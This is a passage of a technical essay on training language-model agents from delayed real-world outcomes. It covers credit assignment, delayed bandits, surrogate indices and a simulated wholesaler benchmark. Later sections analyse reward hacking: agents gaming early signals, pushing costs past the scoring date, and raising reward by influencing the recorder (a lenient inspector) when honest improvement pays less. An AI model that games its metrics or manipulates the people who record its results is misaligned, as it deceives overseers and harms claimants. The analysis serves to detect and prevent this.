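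In small artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than the alternatives, and its advantage grew with the delay. Its results on 52 Atari games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23, with the clearest gains where rewards came late. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the network handles very long sequences poorly and can create spurious rewards. Training on completed episodes also has a familiar problem when applied to court records, because the cases that finish first aren't typical.

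### Working backwards from the result

Hindsight methods ask how much more likely an action was, given how the case ended. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the credit for action $a$ in state $s$, after an episode with return $z$, as

$$1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy's probability of taking the action and $h$ is the probability that it took the action, given the result. A developer can learn $h$ by training a model to predict the action from the state and what happened later, as *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. An action that is equally common in won and lost cases gets no credit.

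In the earlier example of 1,000 appeals, 20% of all cases and 25.4% of the 590 wins included a consultant's letter. The credit for a letter in a won case is therefore $1 - 0.20/0.254 = 0.21$. The ratio $h/\pi$ is 1.27, which is also the win rate with a letter (75%) divided by the overall win rate (59%).

In that example, the letters might have made no difference, because advisers may have requested them for claims that were already stronger. This error is less likely in an agent's own cases, where the developer can save everything the agent saw before it acted. Zhang proves that if the saved text omits something that influenced both the action and the result, it can be impossible to determine even whether the credit should be positive or negative. The cleanest remedy is to restore the same situation, try both actions and compare the results. A developer can do this in a simulator but not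 with a real appeal, because a tribunal won't hear the same appeal twice.

Credit is also harder to assign when actions are written in language, because an agent rarely writes the same letter twice. Jiang and colleagues show that the ratio $h/\pi$ can have unlimited variance when some actions are very rare. They convert each action into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that evidence about one wording of a request also counts for other wordings. Their method then gives more credit to actions that resemble those in successful attempts.

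### Rewarding segments of long tasks

Several other methods from 2026 give separate credit to parts of a language model's attempt. *SHARPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has an agent attempt each task several times and shows one successful attempt to a copy of the agent. It then compares how likely the copy and the original are to produce each segment of a failed attempt, such as a product search or a purchase. A segment gets less of the blame if the copy is more likely to produce it than the original is. A shopping agent that found the right product but chose the wrong size could then keep its way of searching.

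Fu and colleagues list the intermediate results in a reference solution and reward each segment for the number of new ones it reaches. An agent that reaches the final answer by another route gets full credit for the steps it skipped, so it has no reason to imitate the reference.

The table compares success rates after training with one reward for the whole attempt and with credit for each step or segment.

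| Method | Test | One reward | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Simulated household tasks | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Du and colleagues | Simulated online shopping | 66.2% | 75.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Questions that need web searches | 39.5% | 44.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Crafting game | 87% | 93% |
| Fu and colleagues | Artificial maths problems, length 8 | 68.4% | 65.2% |
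| Fu and colleagues | The same, length 16 | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Fu and colleagues | The same, length 24 | 9.1% | 19.1% |

Divided credit helped most on long tasks that the models had some chance of completing, and slightly lowered scores on the shortest maths problems. Fu and colleagues' method scored 53.5% on a 2025 maths competition, compared with 56.0% for training with one reward. The settings behind Du and colleagues' best result on household tasks let a segment's credit rise by at most 19% or fall by at most 4%. Most of that range comes from an adjustment for segment length, so the successful example may not explain all of the 14-point gain. All of these experiments used small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

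Finer credit isn't always better, because estimates for single steps are noisy. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes finer and coarser credit in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's own words were at each step. It reports higher success rates than the comparison methods.

These methods would need changes before they could use official records. Du and colleagues' method requires several attempts at the same task, but an agent gets one ruling per claimant. Fu and colleagues' method requires a list of correct intermediate results, and for an appeal someone would have to write that list based on their own view of what wins. One version of Jiang and colleagues' method suits slow records better because it uses a fixed collection of past successes. It worked almost as well without a reward for the final result. But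 many winning appeals succeed because the claims were strong, so the agent might learn to imitate features of those appeals that had no effect on the ruling.

### What waiting costs

The second difficulty, calendar time, is easiest to study in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among $K$ options and each choice is a complete episode. For example, an agent might choose one of two legal grounds for each new appeal. Its *regret* is how many more appeals it loses, on average, than if it had always used the better ground.

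Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the cost of delay depends on whether conditions are stable. Under stable conditions, each option has a fixed success rate. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, give an algorithm whose regret, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, is at most

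$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i} + \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{K}\sum_i \Delta_i$$

Here $T$ is the number of appeals, $\Delta_i$ is how far ground $i$'s win rate falls below the best ground's, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of outstanding cases at any one time. Only the second term depends on delay.

Suppose the agent files 100 appeals a week, rulings take 37 weeks, and the two grounds win 60% and 50% of the time. About 3,700 appeals are outstanding, so the second term is $3{,}700/2 \times 0.1 = 185$. We can check this directly. For the first 37 weeks the agent has no rulings to learn from, so it uses the worse ground in about half its appeals, or 1,850, and loses about 185 more than if it had always used the better one. After that, the delay causes no further losses, however many years the agent works.

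Under adversarial conditions, the success of each option can change arbitrarily from one appeal to the next, as if an opponent had chosen the results in advance. The regret is then at most about

$$\sqrt{KT} + \sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the total of all the delays, with each delay counted in appeals filed while waiting. If the agent works four times as long with the same lag, $D$ quadruples and the cost of delay doubles. The cost per appeal falls, but the total never stops growing.

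Joulani and colleagues' proofs show where the difference comes from. If success rates are fixed, an old ruling on a ground of appeal is as informative as a new one, so the learner can use rulings in whatever order they arrive. When conditions can change, their algorithm runs many copies of a learner, and each copy waits for the result of one choice before making another. With 3,700 appeals outstanding, the algorithm needs 3,701 copies, and each learns from only a small share of the cases.

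The law usually stays the same for long periods and then changes. An agent might therefore lose roughly another 185 appeals after each major change, unless it can also learn from signals that arrive before the ruling.

A few extremely slow cases need not hurt learning much. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin, 2022) gives the example of a first case that stays open throughout while every later case finishes at once. The maximum delay is enormous, but only one case is ever outstanding. A learner can also ignore some very late results, and each one it ignores adds at most about one loss. The paper's guarantees assume that delays don't depend on what the learner chooses, so they don't cover an agent that makes its own errors slower to detect.

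### Rulings on a retired model

By the time a ruling on a submission arrives, the developer may have replaced the model that wrote it. The new model might never write that submission, so reinforcing it may do little to improve the new model. In principle, importance weighting corrects for the difference between the two models, but it multiplies the ratios of their probabilities across every token. If a submission has 1,300 tokens and the new model gives each one a probability 1% lower than the old model did, the weight for the whole text is $0.99^{1300}$, or about two in a million.

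Common training algorithms avoid such extreme weights by working token by token and clipping each ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. This keeps updates stable when the old and new models are nearly the same, as they are when results arrive within minutes. If the model has changed a lot, many ratios fall outside the range, and clipping them discards some of the old evidence or gives it the wrong weight.

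The bandit proofs avoid the problem by limiting how fast the learner changes. Masoudian and colleagues tune their algorithm to the longest delay and show that the probability of choosing any option can at most double between a choice and its result. A language model developer could hardly accept such a limit, because it would rule out switching to a better base model for most of a year.

Old rulings can inform choices that both models make. They can also train the critic, although its forecasts will describe how cases went when the old model finished them. In either case, the developer should save the old model's probabilities when that model acts, because calculating the ratios later requires either those probabilities or the old weights. The new model can also start from an old episode and continue it in its own way, if the developer can restore the environment.

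### A simulated business with delayed consequences

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built such an environment, SMB Bench. An agent buys fresh produce for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days, and its score is the change in the value of the business. Because the simulation doesn't run in real time, the benchmark mostly tests the problem of assigning credit when many actions share one result.

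Each simulated morning the agent starts a new conversation with only its own notes and the business's records. It can query sales, compare suppliers, place orders and turn on "cover", which buys missing stock locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. Its mistakes have hidden effects. When a product sells out, the records don't show the sales the shop missed. In some quarters, restaurants and caterers that receive short deliveries order less in later weeks. Three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short can reduce a customer's orders by two thirds.

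Sixteen models each played six businesses three times under each of three conditions, for 859 scored runs. In the "normal" condition, short deliveries did not reduce later orders. In the "customer-loss" condition they did, and in the "supplier-shock" condition the cheapest supplier also became unreliable from day 21.

| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver that knows the future | $16,923 |
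| Script based on wholesalers' practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna, the lowest-scoring model | −$8,667 |

Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 finished ahead of the fixed rule of ordering enough to meet recent demand plus a small buffer.

Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely. In 107 of 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. They also replayed episodes in which a model's notes had called for more stock, and placed the orders the notes described. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of the quarter's sales.

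The agents were also slow to connect falling orders with their own short deliveries. Customers reacted to shortfalls in 323 runs. The agent made this connection in writing in 69 of them (21.4%), and it also extended cover to all six customers within three mornings in only 12 (3.7%). Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted that quickly. By contrast, one Gemini 4 Argon run, which had covered two customers from day 2, noticed by day 10 that the other four had cut their orders by about half and covered them the same morning.

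The 3.7% figure makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because an agent that protects its customers from the start has few falling orders to explain. By day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had covered every customer and GPT-6 Astra had covered nearly all customer orders. But after day 14, none of the nine models clearly increased its cover more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, so there is little sign that they reliably learned from the losses during a run.

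### What training changed

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train smaller open models on the same problem. They first rewarded individual decisions about ordering onions. The reward rose, but profit over 90 days fell, because each order also affects delivery fees, spoilage and the cash available for other products.

The next attempt fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs by leading models. In 24 tests that continued existing runs from day 60, the fine-tuned model broke down before the end in 17 and never beat the original run. The public transcripts omitted the leading models' private reasoning, which may be why copying their actions worked so badly.

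The third attempt used old runs as starting points for another model, Qwen3.8-27B. The simulator restored a morning between days 60 and 85, and the model played four continuations to the end. Each got a reward of 1 if it finished with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. All four had the same history and faced the same random events, so differences in profit came from what the model did after that morning. If one of the four succeeded, it received +3 credit and the others received −1. In 8 of 16 groups, all four succeeded or all four failed, so the model learned nothing from those groups.

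Using dollars as the reward worked worse than using a simple win-or-lose reward. A run that crashed scored about −$65,000, so even a poor run that finished looked excellent by comparison. From the same starting points, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the win-or-lose reward.

Bansal and colleagues tested the trained model on a business it hadn't seen, with 12 quarters before training and 12 after.

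| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times it turned cover off mid-quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised the effect of selling out | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be chance. The clearer change is that the model stopped abandoning its cover. The instructions in both tests told it to cover every customer from the first day, so training taught it to follow a good rule more steadily, not to learn the rule from its delayed effects. The model also kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on expensive local purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

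### Costs that fall after the scoring date

Any score with an end date can reward an agent for postponing costs past that date. In SMB Bench, an agent could save money by sending short deliveries in the last week, since the customers wouldn't cut their orders until after day 90. It could also fill the warehouse with produce that counts as an asset but will rot before anyone buys it.

The simulator blocks both tricks by including later losses in the final score. If past shortfalls have reduced customers' orders, it deducts a reserve equal to 30% of the price of the orders it forecasts the business will lose over the next 28 days. It also writes off stock that won't sell before it expires. Suppose a short delivery on the last day saves $100 but will cost the business $150 of orders a week. The reserve is $4 \times 150 \times 0.3 = \$180$, so the agent ends up $80 worse off instead of $100 better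 off.

The write-off led training to discourage the agent's actions in one continuation, even though that continuation had the largest operating gain of its group, $7,135. The agent had bought almost 3.5 tonnes of produce in the last five days. After an $808 write-off and other adjustments, profit was $6,276, just below the original run's $6,576.

A reserve covers only the losses its designers anticipate. A customer who stays away for a year costs more than 28 days of orders. Simulator designers also know exactly how customers will react, while a developer using official records has to estimate later costs from old cases. In the earlier tax example, 1.5% of returns with no penalty after 24 months would still get one. A developer scoring the agent then could deduct 1.5% of the cost of a penalty for each such return. An agent could still gain by making errors that take longer than usual to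 detect. To catch this, the developer would have to keep following a sample of returns after the scoring date and increase the reserve if late penalties exceed the estimate.

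## Using early signals in place of the final record

Within a few weeks of the start of a benefit appeal, the developer can see whether a consultant's letter has arrived, whether the claimant has filed a full statement and whether the department has asked for more evidence. If these early signals predict the ruling well, the developer can train or grade an agent on them months sooner. Cancer trials often measure tumour size for the same reason, because survival takes years to observe.

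### The surrogate index

Statisticians call an early signal that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. A single surrogate rarely captures everything an action does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Their method needs two sets of cases. The old cases have early signals $S$ and final records $Z$, but need not show which action anyone took. The new cases have actions and signals but no records yet. The developer fits a model to the old cases,

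$$h(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[Z \mid S=s,\ X=x,\ \text{old case}]$$

and applies it to the new ones. This prediction is the surrogate index. If the developer chose at random which new cases got the action, the action's estimated effect is the difference in the average index:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(S,X) \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[h(S,X) \mid A=0]$$

In the earlier example, advisers won 75% of appeals with a consultant's letter and 55% of those without. Suppose a randomized trial shows that an agent raises the share of appeals that have a letter by week six from 20% to 60%. The developer can then use the index to predict, without waiting for new rulings, that the win rate will rise from 59% to 67%.

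The estimate equals the action's true effect on the record if three assumptions hold. *Unconfoundedness* means that, among new cases that look alike, the choice of action has nothing to do with how the case would turn out:

$$A \perp \{Z(0), Z(1), S(0), S(1)\} \mid X,\ \text{new case}$$

Here $\perp$ means "is independent of", and $Z(1)$ and $Z(0)$ are the rulings a case would get with and without the action. The assumption fails if a charity's staff phone each claimant and pass the most convincing ones to the agent. The agent's cases will then show better signals because of who the claimants are. Assigning cases to the agent at random prevents this.

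*Surrogacy* means that once the developer knows the signals, the action gives no further information about the record:

$$A \perp Z \mid S, X,\ \text{new case}$$

Suppose the developer measures the signals at week six, but the agent prepares the claimant for a hearing in week 30. Good preparation can win the appeal without changing the week-six signals, so the index doesn't capture its effect. Any agent that keeps working on a case after the measurement is likely to violate the assumption that it affects the outcome only through the signals.

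*Comparability* means that a given set of signals leads to the same results in old and new cases:

$$Z \mid S, X,\ \text{old case} \ \sim\ Z \mid S, X,\ \text{new case}$$

This fails if tribunals have begun to give consultants' letters less weight. The action can also make it fail. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of newspaper articles that only the most loyal subscribers read. If an offer draws in other readers, reading those articles no longer predicts loyalty as well. Similarly, if only consultants who strongly supported a claim used to write letters, a letter will mean less once an agent persuades reluctant ones to write.

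The developer can't check surrogacy with these data, because no case shows both the action and the record. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a Californian job-training experiment whose nine-year results were already in. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside and the programme assignments for Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first six quarters were enough to estimate the nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the real long-term data. The estimate is more precise because it ignores later fluctuations unrelated to the training.

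A precise estimate can still be biased. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen (2026) studied Job Corps, another US training programme, and found that, in some designs, hidden differences between people biased the standard index. Their correction uses indirect measures of the hidden trait. If the trait is ability, for example, these could include test scores from before the training.

### When a better signal means a worse result

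In an invented example, an agent that used to phone each claimant to take a statement now sends an online form instead. The developer's early signal is whether a statement is on file by week six. Of 100 claimants, 50 are organised and win 80% of the time with or without a statement, because they explain themselves well at the hearing. The other 50 struggle to explain their case, and win 60% of the time with a statement and 20% without. The form suits the organised claimants but puts off the others.

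| Claimants | Statements by phone | Wins | Statements by form | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 organised | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| 50 struggling | 20 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| All 100 | 50 | 58 | 60 | 54 |

In the phone period, appeals with a statement won 72% of the time and those without won 44%, so a statement looks like an excellent signal of a win. The form raises the number of statements from 50 to 60, and the index predicts that wins will rise from 58 to about 61. But actual wins fall to 54. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

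This happens even though a statement never hurts anyone's case and the form affects rulings only through statements. The cause is an unrecorded trait, how organised the claimant is, which affects both the signal and the ruling. Organised people filed 60% of the statements taken by phone but 83% of those on the form. Surrogacy fails because the form changes the mix of people who file statements. If the files recorded the trait, the developer could fit the index separately for each group and would correctly predict 54 wins.

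Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe the same problem at streaming services, where people with more free time both watch more and keep their subscriptions longer. Their remedy is to learn the index from many past randomised experiments. They look for a function of the signals whose average matches the average long-term outcome in every experiment:

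$$\mathbb{E}[Z - h(S) \mid \text{experiment}] = 0$$

Random assignment is unrelated to free time, so this removes the influence of free time, as long as the signal's effect on the outcome doesn't depend on the hidden trait. In the online form example it does, since a statement helps one group and makes no difference to the other.

### Tests at Netflix, The Boston Globe and Spotify

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, analysed 200 randomised experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test variants. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days, then compared each variant's predicted effect with the effect they measured directly. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

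That figure makes the index look better than it is, because about 79% of the variants had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have agreed that often. The results for variants that Netflix would have launched based on the index are more informative. Of these, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and they included 65% of all the variants with such a benefit. None turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed improvements, but cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many.

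Predicting a ruling from the first six weeks of a case would be harder than predicting the 63-day average at Netflix from the first 14 days. Those 14 days are included in the average, so part of the prediction is simple arithmetic. A ruling is a single event at the end of a case, so no part of it has been observed by six weeks.

Yang and colleagues tested a surrogate index for choosing actions. *The Boston Globe* offered some digital subscribers an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week, and wanted to know whom to target to maximise long-term revenue. The researchers built an index from each subscriber's payments and reading over six months. After 18 months, they compared a targeting rule based on this index with one learned from actual 18-month revenue. The index-based rule earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Rules based only on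 short-term revenue did not detectably beat offering no discounts.

The two targeting rules agreed on 72% of subscribers, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. A similar rule, aimed at three-year revenue, gave the discount to 21% of subscribers, and two rules that each picked 21% at random would agree on 67%. So the main support for the index is the small difference in revenue, which has a wide confidence interval.

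Signals from the first month alone worked badly, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up. An agent's developer could make a similar mistake by measuring claimants' satisfaction before the agent asks them to do any difficult paperwork.

Yang and colleagues show that a developer can choose well as long as the index ranks the available actions correctly for each kind of case, even if it gets the size of each effect wrong. An index that halves every effect would still lead to the same choices, although it would give a poor estimate of the agent's win rate.

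Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep listening to. To score a show, its existing system multiplied the chance that a user would try it by the number of days, out of the next 60, on which they would then be likely to listen. The system could learn the second number only from people who had discovered the show at least 60 days earlier, so every new show got the same default. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) replaced this default with a model that updates its estimate as listening data come in. The model learns from old shows how listening on each day relates to listening on the others, then uses a new show's first days of data to estimate the rest.

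Spotify compared the two systems in a two-month randomised test involving hundreds of millions of users. Each time the new system showed someone a recently released podcast, it led to over 50% more days of listening on average. Across all podcasts, the gain was 7%. Both gains were measured from actual listening over 60 days, so the test checked the early signals against the outcome they stood in for.

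In simulations with Spotify's data, an algorithm that used only whether users came back on day two kept making poor choices however long it ran. An algorithm that used all the daily data but started without the patterns from old shows did about as badly as one that waited the full 60 days. Early signals are therefore likely to help a developer much less if it has few completed cases.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long run. They also thought the simplest signal, the early value of the same measure, was hard to improve on.

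The exceptions include changes that affect the quality of what users see. When Facebook removed some quality terms, including its clickbait penalty, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but was above the comparison group's by three months. A persuasive but unreliable legal agent might follow Facebook's pattern, getting good results until tribunals stop trusting its submissions.

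The experts warned that public evidence on reversals is scarce, and that companies usually stop experiments early if the effects are very large. They also warned that the narrow confidence intervals from an index do not account for uncertainty about whether its assumptions hold. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment.

Such experiments can also provide the training data. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to predict effects at day 55 from the first 20 days. The method finds past experiments with similar early effects and bases its prediction on how those effects changed over time. It doesn't require surrogacy, and it predicted better than the alternatives tested. But few developers of legal agents will have dozens of completed experiments.

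### How much early observations can reduce the cost of delay

Early signals can also change how much delay harms performance in a bandit problem. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that picks one of $K$ actions, immediately sees one of $m$ states, and learns the result $d$ rounds later. The result depends on the action only through the state, much as surrogacy requires. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest regret an algorithm can guarantee over $T$ rounds grows as follows:

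| How states lead to results | Regret |
|---|---|
| Each state has fixed probabilities | $\sqrt{(K+\min\{m,d\})\,T}$ |
| An adversary sets the results in each round | $\sqrt{(K+d)\,T}$ |

In the adversarial case, the formula is the same as for a learner that sees no states. To prove that states can be useless, Esposito and colleagues imagine that one action always leads to state 1 and every other action to state 2. The learner gains nothing from seeing the state, because it already knows which action it took. The adversary can make either state good or bad in any round, so the learner still has to wait for the results.

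When the probabilities are fixed, early observations can greatly reduce the guaranteed regret. In the earlier example, where an agent chose between two legal grounds and filed 100 appeals a week, $d$ is about 3,700. If the developer also sorts appeals into four states soon after filing, the formulas give $\sqrt{6T}$ instead of $\sqrt{3{,}702\,T}$, so the guaranteed regret is about 25 times smaller over a long enough period.

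However, this advantage takes a long time to appear. Esposito and colleagues' algorithm uses a state's average result as a stand-in only after it has seen $d$ results for that state. For four states, that takes about 14,800 rulings, or nearly three years of appeals. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can avoid some loss from this kind of wait in the worst case. A developer with a good collection of old rulings can skip much of the wait by using them to estimate each state's average result.

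Having too many states also reduces the benefit. In simulations with a delay of 100 rounds, the algorithm's advantage shrank as the number of states rose from 4 to 12. With 14 states and a delay of only 4 rounds, the algorithm did worse than one that ignored the states. A developer should therefore sort appeals into a few broad groups, perhaps by their predicted chance of success, rather than treating each case file as a separate state.

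The guarantee for fixed probabilities holds even if an adversary controls which states the actions lead to. If the developer replaces the agent or the mix of claimants changes, old rulings will still show how often appeals in each state succeed, as long as the institution keeps treating those states the same way.

Real tribunals fall somewhere between the two rows of the table. If judges start giving less weight to consultants' letters in every pending case, the change will affect this month's rulings, and the developer can refit the index even though those appeals began months ago. If a new rule applies only to claims made after a certain date, the index could be wrong until the first rulings on those claims arrive. An institution that changes its standards in response to the agent comes closest to the adversarial case. For example, a tribunal that receives near-identical letters in every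 appeal may soon start to ignore them.

### Accelerated approval of drugs

US drug regulation relies on early signals in a similar way. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For a cancer drug, that measure might be the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company normally has to run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

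Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed up 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%). The FDA had withdrawn 10 and had not yet reached a decision on 7.

The 43% figure probably understates how many of the drugs work. Some trials were unfinished, and a trial can miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. But the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, at least nine of them without proof that patients lived longer or better. Many conversions relied on another early signal, such as the time before the cancer grew. A developer could make the same mistake by checking an agent's week-six signal against a week-twelve signal instead of the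 rulings.

Relying on early signals also affects which treatments researchers work on. Bibaut and colleagues cite evidence that cancer researchers favour treatments they can evaluate with short-term outcomes. Researchers may therefore neglect slow-acting treatments, even if every approved drug works. Similarly, training an agent on week-six signals doesn't reward skills that matter only at the hearing.

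Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Similarly, before training an agent on the early signal, a developer can choose a random sample of cases to track until the final ruling.

### Value functions and simulated hindsight

A learned value function, the critic described in the previous section, can also replace the final record. If the developer uses the critic's estimate at week six as the reward, the critic becomes a surrogate index with the whole case file as its signal. This is riskier than using the critic only to divide credit for a known ruling, because its errors enter the reward directly until the developer retrains it.

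Liang and colleagues instead simulate the missing outcome. In the shopping experiment described earlier, a language model they call a "world model" predicts the consequences of each purchase. The developer can keep these predictions independent of the chatbot's claims by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot then has no incentive to distort it.

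The method also worked for restaurant and course recommendations. Chatbots trained with hindsight on the shopping task did better on separate tests of truthfulness than those trained on immediate ratings. In an online study, the hindsight-trained chatbot left human participants better off and more satisfied. But these outcomes were easy to simulate, because they mostly depended on whether the chosen option had a feature the user wanted.

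Simulating a tribunal is harder. A simulator that reads the agent's submission has the same weakness as the simulated patent examiners, and one that doesn't read it can't distinguish a good submission from a bad one. Simulated hindsight is better suited to advice, such as whether a claimant should accept an offer from the department. A simulator could use the original case file to estimate what the tribunal would have awarded, and the claimant could then rate the agent's advice after seeing the estimate.

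### What happens when the agent optimises the signal

A signal that predicted past rulings accurately can still fail once an agent trains on it, and one cause is selection. Suppose a model scores 100 drafts of a submission, and each score is the draft's true effect on the chance of winning plus a random error. If the effects and the errors each have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the top-scoring draft will score about 18 points above average, but its true effect will be only about 9 points above average. An index fitted well to old cases allows for this by counting only about half of a score's distance above the average.

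This correction works only while the new drafts resemble the old ones, and training changes the drafts. Suppose the agent learns that letters raise its reward and finds a clinic that will sign one for anyone. The share of appeals with a letter rises from 20% to 90%, so the index predicts a win rate of 73%. If the extra letters don't help, the true rate stays at 59%. For most of a year, every update would still reinforce getting them.

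One of the experts in Sigerson and colleagues' review described a similar failure, which they call "metric gaming". A platform might find that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer show who had formed a lasting habit.

The published successes involve much weaker optimisation than training an agent on the signal would. The Netflix study looked back at variants from ordinary product tests, which nobody had designed to score well on the index. *The Boston Globe*'s system could only decide who got a discount. Spotify's system ranked shows by their predicted value, and real listening still improved, which is the best evidence here that a signal can remain useful when a system optimises for it. But that system could only choose which podcasts to show. An agent that writes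 letters, questions witnesses and contacts doctors has far more ways to raise a signal without improving the result.

A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how much the agent changes before new rulings arrive, then refitting the index on the agent's own cases. If the predicted win rate has risen but the rulings haven't improved, the agent has probably learned to exploit the signal. The risk also depends on the signal. The department's decision to concede an appeal is harder to obtain than a letter and gets the claimant a better award, but an agent could still win a concession with false evidence.

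## Why an agent may act on the recorder instead of the outcome

Waiting for the final record stops an agent from gaming an early signal, but the record is also a measurement, made by people who rely on what they read, hear and see. An agent can affect all of that, so it can raise its reward either by improving the outcome or by making the recorder more likely to report a good one.

### When a lenient inspector is worth more than a safe kitchen

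Suppose an agent advises restaurants on food safety and earns a reward of 1 whenever an inspector passes the kitchen. Let $p$ be the probability that the kitchen is safe, $s$ the probability that the inspector passes a safe kitchen, and $f$ the probability that the inspector wrongly passes an unsafe one. The probability of a favourable record is

$$P(Z=1) = ps + (1-p)f$$

Differentiating gives the value of each kind of effort:

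$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial p} = s-f \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial f} = 1-p$$

Suppose the inspector passes 90% of safe kitchens ($s = 0.9$) and 10% of unsafe ones ($f = 0.1$). If half of the agent's kitchens are safe ($p = 0.5$), making another 10% of all its kitchens safe raises the pass rate by 8 percentage points, while getting the inspector to pass another 10% of the unsafe ones raises it by 5. If only a tenth of the kitchens are safe, the gains are 8 points and 9 points. In general, the pass rate rises by $s - f = 0.8$ per unit of $p$ and by $1 - p$ per unit of $f$, so the agent gains more from a more lenient inspector than from an equal increase in $p$ once $p$ falls below 0.2.

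So an agent has the most to gain from influencing the recorder when its cases are hard or its work is poor. If a task is impossible, $p$ stays at 0 and the agent can earn reward only from the recorder's mistakes.

Making the inspector more lenient also reduces the value of honest work. Once $f$ has risen to 0.3, making the kitchen safer adds only 0.6 per unit to the reward, and further leniency adds more than that whenever $p$ is below 0.4. With some records, $f$ is high before the agent has influenced anyone. For example, many people who reoffend are never convicted, so an agent rewarded for each person with no proven reoffence would face a high $f$ from the start.

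The threshold of 0.2 applies to influence that helps only unsafe kitchens. If the agent makes the inspector more lenient, $s$ and $f$ might rise together, which gains $p + (1-p) = 1$ per unit. This exceeds $s-f$ for any $p$, although in this example $s$ can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches its limit.

Costs can outweigh all of this. If a unit of $p$ costs the agent $c_p$ in effort and a unit of $f$ costs $c_f$, leniency is the better buy when

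$$p < 1 - (s-f)\,\frac{c_f}{c_p}$$

With the original numbers, the threshold is 0.6 if gaining leniency takes half as much effort as improving safety. If gaining leniency takes at least 25% more effort, improving safety is always the better choice. An influence that affects many cases at once can take very little effort per case. For example, persuading an inspector to be more lenient takes the same effort whether that inspector visits one of the agent's kitchens or fifty.

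The agent may also get caught. Suppose auditors eventually discover a fraction $q$ of improperly influenced records, and the developer deducts a penalty $K$ for each one discovered before it computes the final reward at time $T$. The agent's expected gain is

$$(1-p)\,\Delta f - q\,F(T)\,K$$

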